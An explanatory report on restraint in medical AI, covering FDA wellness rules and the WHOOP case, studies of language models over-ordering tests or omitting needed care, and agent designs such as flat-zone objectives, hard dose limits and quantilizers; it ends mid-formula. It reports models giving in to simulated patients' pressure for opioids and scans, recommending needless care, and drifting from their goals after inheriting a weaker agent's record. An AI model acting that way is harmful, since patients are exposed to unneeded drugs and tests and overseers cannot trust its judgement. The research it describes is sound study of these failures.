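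1. The athlete needs the drug to treat a diagnosed condition, supported by clinical evidence.
2. The drug probably won't improve performance beyond what a return to the athlete's normal state of health would bring.
3. It is an accepted treatment, and there is no reasonable alternative that the rules permit.
4. The need for it doesn't result from earlier doping.

The second condition is that treatment may not take the athlete beyond "normal", meaning the health this athlete would have without the disease. This limit is fairly easy to apply to insulin but much harder to apply to testosterone, because levels in healthy young men range from roughly 260 to 920 ng/dL and usually nobody knows where in that range an athlete was before he became ill.

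It matters where an athlete's testosterone falls within the normal range. In 2001 the US hormone researcher Shalender Bhasin and colleagues shut down natural testosterone production in 61 healthy young men and gave them different doses of the hormone for 20 weeks. Men held at about 300 ng/dL had no clear gain in lean mass, while men held at about 540 ng/dL gained more than 3 kg. Both levels are normal, so a doctor could return an athlete to the normal range and still give him a real advantage.

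WADA's medical guidance bases exemptions on the cause of a low testosterone level. An athlete who has lost his testicles to cancer can get one, but not an athlete whose testosterone is low because of age, excess weight or hard training. Nevada's athletic commission was looser and allowed some fighters to use testosterone on the grounds that their levels were low. Critics objected that past steroid use can cause low levels. In February 2014 the commission stopped trying to tell the cases apart and stopped granting these exemptions.

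The exemption system seems to have held up reasonably well overall. At the five Olympic Games from 2010 to 2018, fewer than 1% of athletes competed with an exemption, and those athletes weren't clearly more likely than others to win medals. Those figures could hide individual abuses, but an athlete has to produce medical evidence, and doctors who don't work for the athlete decide whether it is good enough.

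### Wellness and medicine in US device law

A company can gain much more from a convenient description of its product under US device law. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Under the same guidance, the FDA also doesn't intend to check other low-risk wellness products against its rules for devices.

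Whether a product qualifies depends heavily on the claims its maker makes.

| Wellness claim | Claim that falls outside the wellness category |
|---|---|
| Increase muscle size | Treat muscle atrophy |
| Enhance sexual performance | Treat erectile dysfunction |
| Manage stress | Treat an anxiety disorder |
| Help with weight loss goals | Treat obesity |

Claims to improve concentration, decision-making or learning capacity also count as wellness, so the law regulates enhancement more lightly than treatment. This is backwards if enhancement should face a higher burden of proof. The FDA notes that placing a product in the wellness category doesn't establish that it is safe or that it works.

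The arrangement can reasonably be defended, because relying on a useless treatment for an anxiety disorder may keep someone from getting a good one, while buying a useless relaxation app mostly wastes money. The guidance also has a second test, for risk, which a company can't pass by rewording its claims. A device that stimulates the brain to improve memory fails because of the danger from electrical stimulation. A glucose sensor with tiny needles fails because it pierces the skin, even if the maker tells people with diabetes not to use it. The policy doesn't cover drugs or supplements.

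The guidance also limits what a wellness product can tell its user. The product can display values, ranges and trends, and suggest seeing a professional when a value is outside the range suitable for wellness use. It can't call the value abnormal, name a disease, give a clinical threshold or recommend a treatment. At an online town hall about the guidance, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras gave the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, a common threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heart rate). A wearable can alert the user when their heart rate reaches 100 and tell them it was high, but it can't mention tachycardia or the number 100.

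Deoras added that alerts may include thresholds that users choose or that come from typical values in the "user community". A product may therefore show its users a cut-off based on typical values among its other customers, but not one that a guideline committee has based on trials. This keeps wellness products from appearing to give medical advice, but it also means users don't see the number that would help them judge how worried to be.

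It is less clear how this applies to agents. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address products that use AI, and that questions remain about generative AI. An agent that adjusted drug doses would clearly be outside the wellness category, because the guidance excludes products whose outputs guide treatment decisions. An agent that gave advice on sleep, diet and exercise could be inside it. Deoras says some software that makes wellness recommendations from a separate glucose monitor's readings could be too, even though the monitor is a medical device.

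### The WHOOP dispute

The case that tested this line involved WHOOP, which makes a fitness band. In 2025 the company launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In a warning letter on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), the FDA accused the company of selling a medical device without authorisation.

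The FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever WHOOP says it is for. It also objected to a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones, and quoted WHOOP's website, which had advertised "medical-grade" insights. The company's disclaimers didn't change the FDA's view, because some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency worried most that a falsely low reading might reassure someone with hypertension, who would then blame a high reading at the doctor's surgery on nerves and go without treatment.

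WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that August. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, thought the FDA's argument went too far, since bathroom scales would also be medical devices if any measurement used in a diagnosis counted. But Karow, who advises device companies, was just as critical of WHOOP for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical devices, while insisting that this one wasn't medical.

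The FDA then changed its position. Its January 2026 guidance lists a wrist-worn device that reports blood pressure along with sleep and pulse as an example of an acceptable wellness product. WHOOP dropped the "medical-grade" wording and, according to MedTech Dive, adjusted the boundaries on its dial so that users wouldn't think the feature was classifying their blood pressure clinically. On 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), which says that the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", so the decision covers only that version.

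The trade publication SGI Europe concluded that the test is now "intent and interface, not the measurement itself". This is a fair summary, and it shows how easily a company can satisfy a rule based on stated purpose. WHOOP still estimates blood pressure, and a falsely low estimate could still mislead someone with hypertension. The guidance requires makers to validate such values, but Deoras said there are no specific requirements for how they do it, and the FDA only encourages them to publish the results.

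A developer could do the same with an agent that coaches people with high blood pressure, by removing the word "hypertension" and calling it a recovery coach. A limit on what the agent can do, such as a ban on changing doses or ordering scans, would be much harder to get around than a limit on what it is for.

### Companies that sell "optimal" ranges

Some companies have replaced the normal range with a narrower one. InsideTracker, for example, sells blood tests to consumers and marks an "optimal" zone for each result. Some clinics that offer thyroid care aim for a TSH below about 2 or 2.5, although the usual laboratory upper limit is around 4.

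A narrower range flags more healthy people. Suppose a company defines the optimal zone for each test as the middle half of healthy results, and a healthy customer has 20 independent tests. On average, ten results will be outside their optimal zones, compared with one outside ordinary reference ranges. The chance that all 20 are optimal is about one in a million, so an agent told to make them all optimal would almost never be able to stop. A company that also sells repeat tests or supplements has a financial interest in those extra flags.

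A narrower range is sometimes justified. The statin trials support a low "optimal" level for LDL cholesterol, but the TRUST trial doesn't support lowering older people's TSH.

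## Do today's medical AI systems do too much or too little?

Whether a medical AI agent needs outside limits depends partly on what AI systems do without them, and the studies seem to conflict. In some, the systems recommended far more tests than doctors did. In another, they turned down nearly every needless test, and in yet another, their most dangerous mistakes were omissions. Nearly all of this research tested language models that gave advice on a written case rather than agents that could act on their own advice.

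### Care plans at three times the cost

The strongest evidence that AI systems do too much comes from a study led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. The researchers gave AI systems the patient information from 200 anonymised notes on US outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a care plan for each patient. Other language models then extracted the orders from the AI and physicians' plans, and the researchers priced them at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the physicians' plans $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

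Accounts of the study differ on how many systems it tested. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports an average of $314 for 20 general-purpose models, with a range of $209 to $599. Stanford Health Policy counts 24 systems, including some built for medicine. The medical systems are probably the other four, and they were no more restrained than the rest.

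Tests made up about half of the difference ($176 per visit compared with $71), and specialist referrals made up most of the other half. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs. Much of the extra testing was in the 66.5% of visits where physicians had ordered no tests. The AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system.

The most common additions were routine tests: a full blood count, a metabolic panel, HbA1c, TSH and a lipid panel. The problem is bigger than the roughly $60 Medicare pays for all five, because they produce about 30 results, and a healthy person will on average have one or two of those falsely flagged as abnormal. Tests like these would turn up many TSH results like the tired 75-year-old's 5.2, including in people who felt well.

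The researchers also told the systems to be cost-conscious, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money. These prompts lowered the cost but didn't close the gap. The systems could therefore drop some of the extra orders when told to, which suggests they had added them by default. But the lower cost doesn't show better judgement, because a model told to save money could drop a useful test as easily as a useless one.

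Some of the extra care was worth having. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. Most of the extra care lacked that support, but this doesn't make it wasteful, since guidelines don't cover every decision.

The comparison also assumes that a note records everything the physician did. A doctor might order blood tests through a separate system, or skip a TSH test because last month's result was normal, and write neither down. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, so the researchers couldn't check them against patients' full records. Missing orders are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the notes would have to leave out more than two-thirds of the care that physicians ordered. The physicians' extra information is harder to rule out as an explanation. They had examined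 the patient and could ask another question, while the AI had only the text.

### The same symptoms in different words

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by giving doctors and models the same written cases. These included medical exam questions, messages from cancer patients and posts from a Reddit medical forum. Doctors and five language models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Three doctors read the original version of each case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

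Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender in the cases, or made the patient sound more emphatic or more hesitant, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. In one post, a 28-year-old reported that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezed, and the emphatic version only added the word "really". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the emphatic versions.

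A rewrite could accidentally change what a patient needs, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, where the physicians' verdict was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
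| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

A model could score about 84% on each question by always giving the more common answer, so high accuracy can hide a tendency to favor one answer. Llama was 89.5% accurate on whether patients should come in, but it scored only 69% when patients who needed a visit and patients who didn't counted equally. MedGemma, the only model in the group built for medicine, had the lowest overall accuracy.

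The physicians had an advantage in this comparison, since the correct answers came from their own votes. At least two of any three physicians must agree with their majority, so as a group they couldn't have scored below 67% on the original cases. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and current ones may be more consistent. The study is still a warning for anyone building an agent that takes messages from patients, because a patient who writes anxiously could get a scan that a calmer patient with the same symptoms wouldn't.

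### When models decline the test

Newer evidence is more favourable. In October 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study by Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health provider Clalit, with Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and Stav Andelman. They based it on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. Blizovsky (2026) explains in *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (in Hebrew) that the team turned 15 of these recommendations into 225 scenarios. In some, the patient needed no test or treatment. In matching scenarios, the researchers added details that justified one, so they could count both unnecessary recommendations and missed ones.

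The six commercial models did well both at holding back and at recommending necessary interventions. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that they correctly held back in 94.6% of the cases where the patient needed nothing, and wrongly advised against a necessary intervention in only 0.6%. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the models would make nine needless recommendations for each necessary one they withheld. A doctor who considered a missed intervention nine times as bad as a needless one would then judge the two kinds of error equally serious overall.

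The averages hide some poor results. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. For small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by accident, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8%. That is worrying because many people in South Korea had surgery for harmless thyroid cancers after ultrasound scans. Laban also told Swan that different chatbots gave sharply conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of needless testing ranging from below 10% to 80%. A clinic's choice of model could therefore matter more than any average.

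Ariel's explanation is that models learned medicine from what doctors write, picked up doctors' bad habits along with it, and make mistakes "where we doctors ourselves hesitate". If so, they will be least reliable in the cases where an agent most needs good judgement.

Models declined 95% of needless interventions in one study and tripled the cost of care in another. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Each Choosing Wisely scenario was built around a particular test or treatment that a well-known campaign advises against, whereas a care plan is open-ended and gives a model many opportunities to add something. Suppose a visit offers 15 chances to recommend a needless test, and a model declines each with a probability of 94.6%, independently of the others. It will add at least one needless test in 57% of visits, which is within the range that the *NEJM AI* study found among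 patients whose physicians ordered none. This example is invented and the match is partly luck, but it shows why a low error rate per test isn't enough for an agent that considers many tests.

### When the patient insists

The Choosing Wisely study didn't test how models respond when a patient argues. In *Asking the Chatbot Whether to Get Tested?* (Gueta, 2026; also in Hebrew), Ariel gives the example of someone who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason for one. The procedure involves sedation and can injure the bowel. Ariel thinks that models have become much better at holding their position when they detect a danger, but that people can still eventually persuade them to change it.

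In SycoEval-EM, a simulation from January 2026, the model under test played a doctor. Another AI system played an emergency patient who pressed for care that Choosing Wisely advises against, such as a scan or an opioid prescription. Across 1,875 conversations with 20 models, the models gave in to 38.8% of requests for imaging and 25.0% of requests for opioids. Some models never gave in, and at least one always did. More capable models didn't reliably refuse more often.

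Each of the patient's persuasion tactics succeeded between 30% and 36% of the time, so teaching a model to resist one of them wouldn't fix the problem. But patients in real emergency departments may be less persistent than a program designed to persuade, and human doctors also give in to such requests, so the figures don't show that the models were worse than human doctors.

These results also weaken the case for letting an agent pursue enhancement only when a patient requests it, because an agent that gives in under pressure would provide even a harmful drug to anyone who kept asking.

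### Screening advice

Researchers have a clearer standard for screening, because expert panels publish advice on who should have which test. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared language models with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that evaluates preventive care. Agreement varied, but it was much better in newer models, and some prompt wordings improved it. Models mostly departed from the panel's advice by avoiding a definite statement rather than by plainly recommending the wrong thing.

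Vague advice can lead to too much care or too little. Suppose a 55-year-old heavy smoker and a 30-year-old who has never smoked get the same advice from a model, that lung screening "may be worth discussing". The smoker may miss a scan that could save their life, and the younger patient may seek one they don't need. A chatbot can stop at this advice, but an agent has to decide whether to order the scan, so results from chatbots don't predict very well what an agent would do.

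The wording of a prompt can also change how models rank different kinds of prevention. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of preventive services with physicians'. For one patient, the ratings of six models didn't differ detectably from the physicians' with one prompt, but those of six out of seven models did with another. A developer who has checked an agent's preventive advice would therefore need to check it again after changing the prompt.

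### What the systems leave out

All of these studies either look mainly for unnecessary care or compare models with existing advice. The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) also measures harm from omissions. Its cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions across these cases, with about three ratings per action, based on how appropriate each action was and how much harm a mistake could cause.

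NOHARM scores systems on safety, completeness and restraint. Safety measures how rarely following a system's advice would cause serious harm, whether through a bad action or a missing one. Completeness measures how many of the clearly appropriate actions the system recommends. Restraint measures how well it avoids actions of doubtful value.

As a simplified example, suppose a 60-year-old man is tired, and a blood test has already shown that he has iron-deficiency anaemia. At his age, the cause may be a bleeding bowel cancer. Say that experts consider four actions necessary: a referral for endoscopy to look for bleeding, iron tablets, a test for coeliac disease and a review of his painkillers, some of which can cause bleeding. They consider six other tests, including TSH, HbA1c and a lipid panel, to be of doubtful value.

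| Plan | Necessary actions included (completeness) | Doubtful tests avoided (restraint) | Endoscopy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend everything | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Iron tablets and four routine tests | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | No |
| Reassure him and do nothing | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | No |
| Endoscopy, iron tablets and the coeliac test | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | Yes |

Reassuring the man would show perfect restraint, but he could die as a result. In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, a policy of always reassuring did badly for this reason. Across the 31 models in that version, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. The most restrained models tended to omit necessary actions, while the least restrained were more likely to recommend something harmful.

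The newest version has 1,100 tasks and tests 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the worst system's advice could have led to severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors across all the systems, up from about 77% of errors in the first version, which supports the earlier finding about omissions. The finding about intermediate restraint is less secure because it is neither repeated nor withdrawn in the new version's main results. For now, it is best treated as a finding about models from 2025.

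The benchmark's expansion is also smaller than it looks. It grew from 100 to 1,100 tasks, but the number of rated actions stayed at 4,249, so the new tasks seem to rely on the same expert judgements. Any blind spots those experts had would affect both versions.

The new version includes a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians. Those with AI assistance gave better advice than those with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. This complicates the *NEJM AI* study's conclusion that the clinician who has seen the patient should decide what to order, because a clinician who removes needless tests from an AI plan may also remove necessary actions.

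### Doing too much and too little at once

A single plan can do both too much and too little. If an AI system gave the anaemic man iron tablets and four routine tests, a study of costs would count several unnecessary tests, and NOHARM would count the missing endoscopy as a dangerous omission. An AI system can easily add routine tests because they are plausible for almost any tired patient, but to order the endoscopy it has to notice that iron deficiency in a man of 60 needs an explanation. In the triage benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-32B had high rates of both harm and unnecessary escalation on some questions.

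The studies also covered different kinds of patients. In the *NEJM AI* study, two-thirds of the visits led to no tests, so a system that added tests by default was bound to look excessive. In NOHARM's cases, a primary care doctor had been unsure enough to ask a specialist. Such patients are more likely to need something that nobody has done yet, so a system has more opportunities to make a serious omission.

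The two studies also used different standards to judge the answers. The *NEJM AI* study compared them with the treating physician's plan, so a useful test that the physician forgot made the AI appear to do too much. NOHARM used specialists' ratings and focused on severe harm. A needless lipid panel seldom causes severe harm, while a missed cancer often does, so omissions would probably make up most of the severe errors even if needless tests were far more common. Overdiagnosis is also hard for experts to recognize in a single case.

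Agents need to get better at telling necessary tests from unnecessary ones, so it would be a mistake simply to tell them to do less. A limit of two tests per visit would cut the routine panels, but an agent could obey it by ordering TSH and HbA1c and still never mention the endoscopy. Telling the agent to be more thorough might add the endoscopy along with ten other tests.

### Why the systems behave this way

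Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers train models to be generally helpful and harmless, and often test medical models on factual questions, which don't require weighing a scan's benefit against its harms. A longer list of suggestions can easily seem more helpful to a reader who doesn't have to live with the consequences. The *NEJM AI* researchers compare the result to defensive medicine, where doctors order tests mainly to avoid being sued. Although a model can't be sued, it may have learned the habit from doctors.

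More medical knowledge may not be enough to fix this overuse. Among human doctors, knowledge and restraint seem to go together. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 US internists and nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a knowledge assessment were less likely to receive any of 25 low-value services. This is an association, and knowledgeable doctors may differ in other ways. But AI systems built for medicine showed no such advantage in the *NEJM AI* study. NOHARM's clinical tools did make fewer harmful errors than general-purpose models, but they may still order just as many routine tests.

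Missing context is another likely cause. A doctor can see that a patient looks well, remember last year's results, or arrange to see them again next week. A model that has one chance to write a plan can't count on any of this, so it may ask for everything at once. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* offers evidence that context matters. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics, who had seen the same patients, found little or no improvement.

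This is also a reason to be careful with benchmarks that rely on written cases, including NOHARM and the triage study. An expert who reads a case is missing the same information as the model, and may approve a plan that a doctor in the room would reject.

Finally, models usually aren't penalized for ordering needless tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a system investigates a case step by step, asking questions and requesting tests. The benchmark puts a price on each test, partly to discourage systems from ordering scans and biopsies indiscriminately. The *NEJM AI* study suggests that this can work, since the systems it tested ordered less when prompts mentioned cost.

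But spending more on tests can also make diagnoses more accurate. *MedAction* (2026) trained a model to diagnose patients over several rounds of tests, and tried it on 100 difficult cases. The trained model ordered about $1,011 of tests per case, compared with $841 before training, because it investigated for longer. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 70%. The extra testing cost about $700 for each additional correct diagnosis, which many patients with a serious illness would willingly pay. The trained model also spent less and was more accurate than OpenAI's o3-mini, which ordered $1,162 of tests per case and was right 62% of the time.

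These were hard cases that called for a diagnosis, and another language model graded the answers. The same persistence would be much less useful for a healthy person whose blood test is slightly outside the normal range, since there may be no disease to find. A developer who wants restraint therefore can't set the same penalty for ordering a test for everyone.

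## How can restraint be written into an agent?

Since no single penalty for ordering tests suits every patient, developers need other ways to build in restraint. They can change the agent's goal, block some of its actions, keep it close to what doctors already do, or make it wait unless it has a good reason to act. Most of these methods come from control engineering or AI safety research. Automated insulin delivery is the main example with a long record of use in patients.

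### A zone instead of a score

An agent that maximises a health score x always gains from a higher x. A flat-zone objective gives no reward for movement inside a range from L to U, and penalises values outside it:

R(x) = −a(L − x)² if x is below L

R(x) = 0 if x is between L and U

R(x) = −b(x − U)² if x is above U

Suppose the zone for systolic blood pressure is 110 to 130 and b is 1. The penalty is 25 points at a pressure of 135, 400 points at 150, and zero at both 112 and 128. The agent therefore gains a lot by treating a pressure of 150 but nothing by lowering 128 to 118.

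This objective still doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. Once the pressure is in the zone, leaving the patient alone and swapping one drug for another score equally well, so each action needs a small penalty. Tests need a penalty too, because an agent that is 95% sure the pressure is in the zone can always become a little surer by taking another reading. The zone also applies only to the pressure, so holding it at 125 with four drugs scores as well as holding it there with one.

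Biologists call keeping a variable within bounds homeostasis. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argued that AI safety tests had neglected homeostatic goals, and introduced a set of simple simulated worlds to test them. In a discussion of *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential*, a commenter objected that an agent with bounded goals could still build a second agent that optimises without limit. The author agreed that it could, and replied that bounded goals are necessary but not sufficient.

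### Language models that drift out of the zone

Telling a language model about a zone doesn't guarantee that it will stay there. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a number to hold near a target. At each step the model chose how much to add, and a random fluctuation then moved the number up or down. There was no penalty within 10 of the target, but outside that zone the penalty was ten times the distance from the target. The model also earned a point for every unit it added, so the reward wasn't completely flat inside the zone. Each model played ten rounds of 100 steps and had access to its past actions and rewards throughout.

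Both models mostly succeeded when they had one number to manage, but with two independent numbers they sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one of GPT-4o mini's rounds, the second number was almost 11,000 above its target of 100 by step 99. The model added another 325 units at that step, which earned it 325 points and a penalty of about 110,000, so it wasn't exploiting the small bonus for adding units. In another round, the model did well for 41 steps before one number began to climb.

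Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, or fallen back on maximising when the task became confusing. They also suspect that models with two goals find it hard to "wait and do nothing", which was the right response whenever a number was too high. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that has to leave slightly abnormal results alone.

These were small, old models, and the study doesn't report how often they failed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a stock-trading simulation were good at keeping to their goal under pressure, but often drifted when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A medical agent could have the same problem when it takes over a patient from a system that had been raising a dose every month. Having ordinary software compare the number with the zone at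 every step is safer than relying on the language model to remember the zone.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An automated delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and a control program sets the dose. Many of these programs use model predictive control. These programs predict how glucose will change over the next few hours under different insulin doses and pick the sequence of doses with the lowest expected penalty. The pump delivers only the first dose, and the program repeats the calculation a few minutes later with a new reading.

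Trials usually measure the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The top of this zone is well above 100, the usual upper reference limit for fasting glucose, partly because glucose rises after meals. A wide zone also keeps the controller from overcorrecting for small changes in noisy sensor readings.

The penalties are uneven because low glucose is more dangerous in the short term. A reading 40 below 110 is 70, on the edge of hypoglycaemia, while a reading 40 above it is 150, which needs no urgent action. The pump also can't take insulin back. A patent for tuning such devices, *US 12,311,146 B2* (USPTO, 2025), describes a cost function with separate weights for time outside the range and time below it. A simple version would be:

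cost = w₁ × hours outside the range + w₂ × hours below the range

If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 4, an hour of high glucose adds 1 to the penalty and an hour of low glucose adds 5. A cautious setting that leaves the patient high for six hours a day has a penalty of 6. A more aggressive setting, with three hours high and one hour low, has a penalty of 8. The device would choose the cautious setting even though it keeps the patient in range for two fewer hours a day.

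The zone can also change with the patient's circumstances. Exercise makes hypoglycaemia more likely, so Licini et al. (2026) designed a controller that aims for a higher range before, during and after exercise that the patient has announced.

Automated insulin delivery has improved glucose control in trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled ten trials and found that the systems added 11.5 percentage points to time in range, about two and three-quarter hours a day. They also slightly reduced the time that glucose was too low. The gain was larger at night, when no meals disrupt the predictions. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, among participants who started with fairly good control, those using automated delivery spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than those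 using injections, or more than an hour less a day.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials and found that adults with type 2 diabetes gained even more time in range, about 22 percentage points. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 dialysis patients whose time in range rose from 38% to 53%. The system improved the timing of the insulin without increasing the total dose. One patient had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running.

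Time in range is a surrogate marker, but fewer episodes of hypoglycaemia are a benefit patients feel directly. It is less clear how far this success extends to other agents. Insulin controllers adjust one drug, measure its effects within hours and treat people already known to need it. An agent treating the tired 75-year-old would have to decide whether she needs a drug at all, and her TSH would take weeks to respond to each dose.

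### Hard limits on doses and tests

A developer can also leave the goal alone and limit what the agent may do to reach it. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which describes treatment as a series of patient states and actions. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ κᵢ for every i

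Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward and γ reduces the weight of later steps. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as radiation or time with low oxygen, and κᵢ is its limit. E is the average over all possible outcomes.

Limiting only the average is a weakness. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the framework gives only statistical guarantees of safety. An agent limited to an average of two CT scans per patient could give 20 scans to one patient in ten and none to the others.

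For doses and tests, a limit on every action is usually better. Software outside the agent can reject any order that breaks one of these rules:

- The dose never exceeds D.
- The dose never changes by more than Δ within a set number of weeks.
- The agent orders no more than N tests before a doctor reviews the case.

These limits hold for every patient, as long as the agent has no way around the software. However, they restrict only what is counted. If a metabolic panel counts as one test, an agent can stay within a limit of two tests and still produce more than 20 results. A limit that allows only slow dose changes suits levothyroxine, but it could kill someone who needs insulin urgently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object more generally in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing good constraints.

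### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has often been used to test agents that learn from patient records. Doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The best-known early system, the AI Clinician of 2018, learned from intensive care records to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its developers estimated that its choices would save more lives than doctors' choices, but they based this on old records, not on patients treated using the system.

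In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) added explicit limits to an agent trained on records of 18,923 intensive care stays, divided into four-hour steps. They rewarded the agent for reducing a standard score of organ failure. The constraints were an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. They also trained a "guardian", a program that detects combinations of patient state and treatment with few close matches in the records, and limited how often the agent could enter them.

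With the constraints alone, the agent reduced the number of steps with unsafe oxygen or urine output in simulation. But it almost never agreed with the doctors' decisions, and its fluid doses scored about 76 times worse than theirs on a measure of abrupt changes. The simulation had data on few or no real patients treated this way, so its prediction that the patients would be safe was very unreliable. With the guardian, the agent agreed with doctors 55% of the time and changed doses about as smoothly as they did.

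Yan and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind stays within its limits on average, with a probability of at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, if designers tighten the limits to allow for errors in the simulation. β is the accepted chance of entering unfamiliar situations, and δ is the chance that a statistical estimate is badly wrong. If both are 2%, the guaranteed probability is at least 88%. They also estimate from records that mortality would fall from 6.3% to 1.4%, which would be an astonishing improvement for sepsis.

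Newer work has the same limitation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) doesn't test its policy on live patients, so it reports measures such as how often the policy agrees with clinicians. Agreement is reassuring, but an agent that always agreed with clinicians would be no better than they are. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a tension between imitating clinicians, which stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, and trying to maximise good outcomes, which drifts towards treatments that can't be verified from the records.

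The system in that paper uses a language model trained on doctors' decisions to propose several doses a doctor might choose, and a second program to pick the one with the best estimated long-term result. The language model writes its explanation only after the dose is chosen, so a persuasive argument can't affect the choice.

### Choosing among the things doctors do

A quantilizer makes a similar compromise and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, which might crash the market in the process because nobody told it not to. A quantilizer for medicine would work like this:

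1. Estimate P, the probability that a doctor would choose each possible plan for this patient.
2. Rank the plans by a score, such as the predicted improvement in symptoms.
3. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a share q of P.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to P.

If q is 10%, the agent chooses from the top tenth of what doctors would do. If q is 100%, it simply imitates them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact formula. Apart from ties at the cut-off, a plan in the top group has the probability P(a)/q and every other plan has a probability of zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among doctors. It follows that for any harm c, including one that the designers never thought of:

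expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from doctors / q

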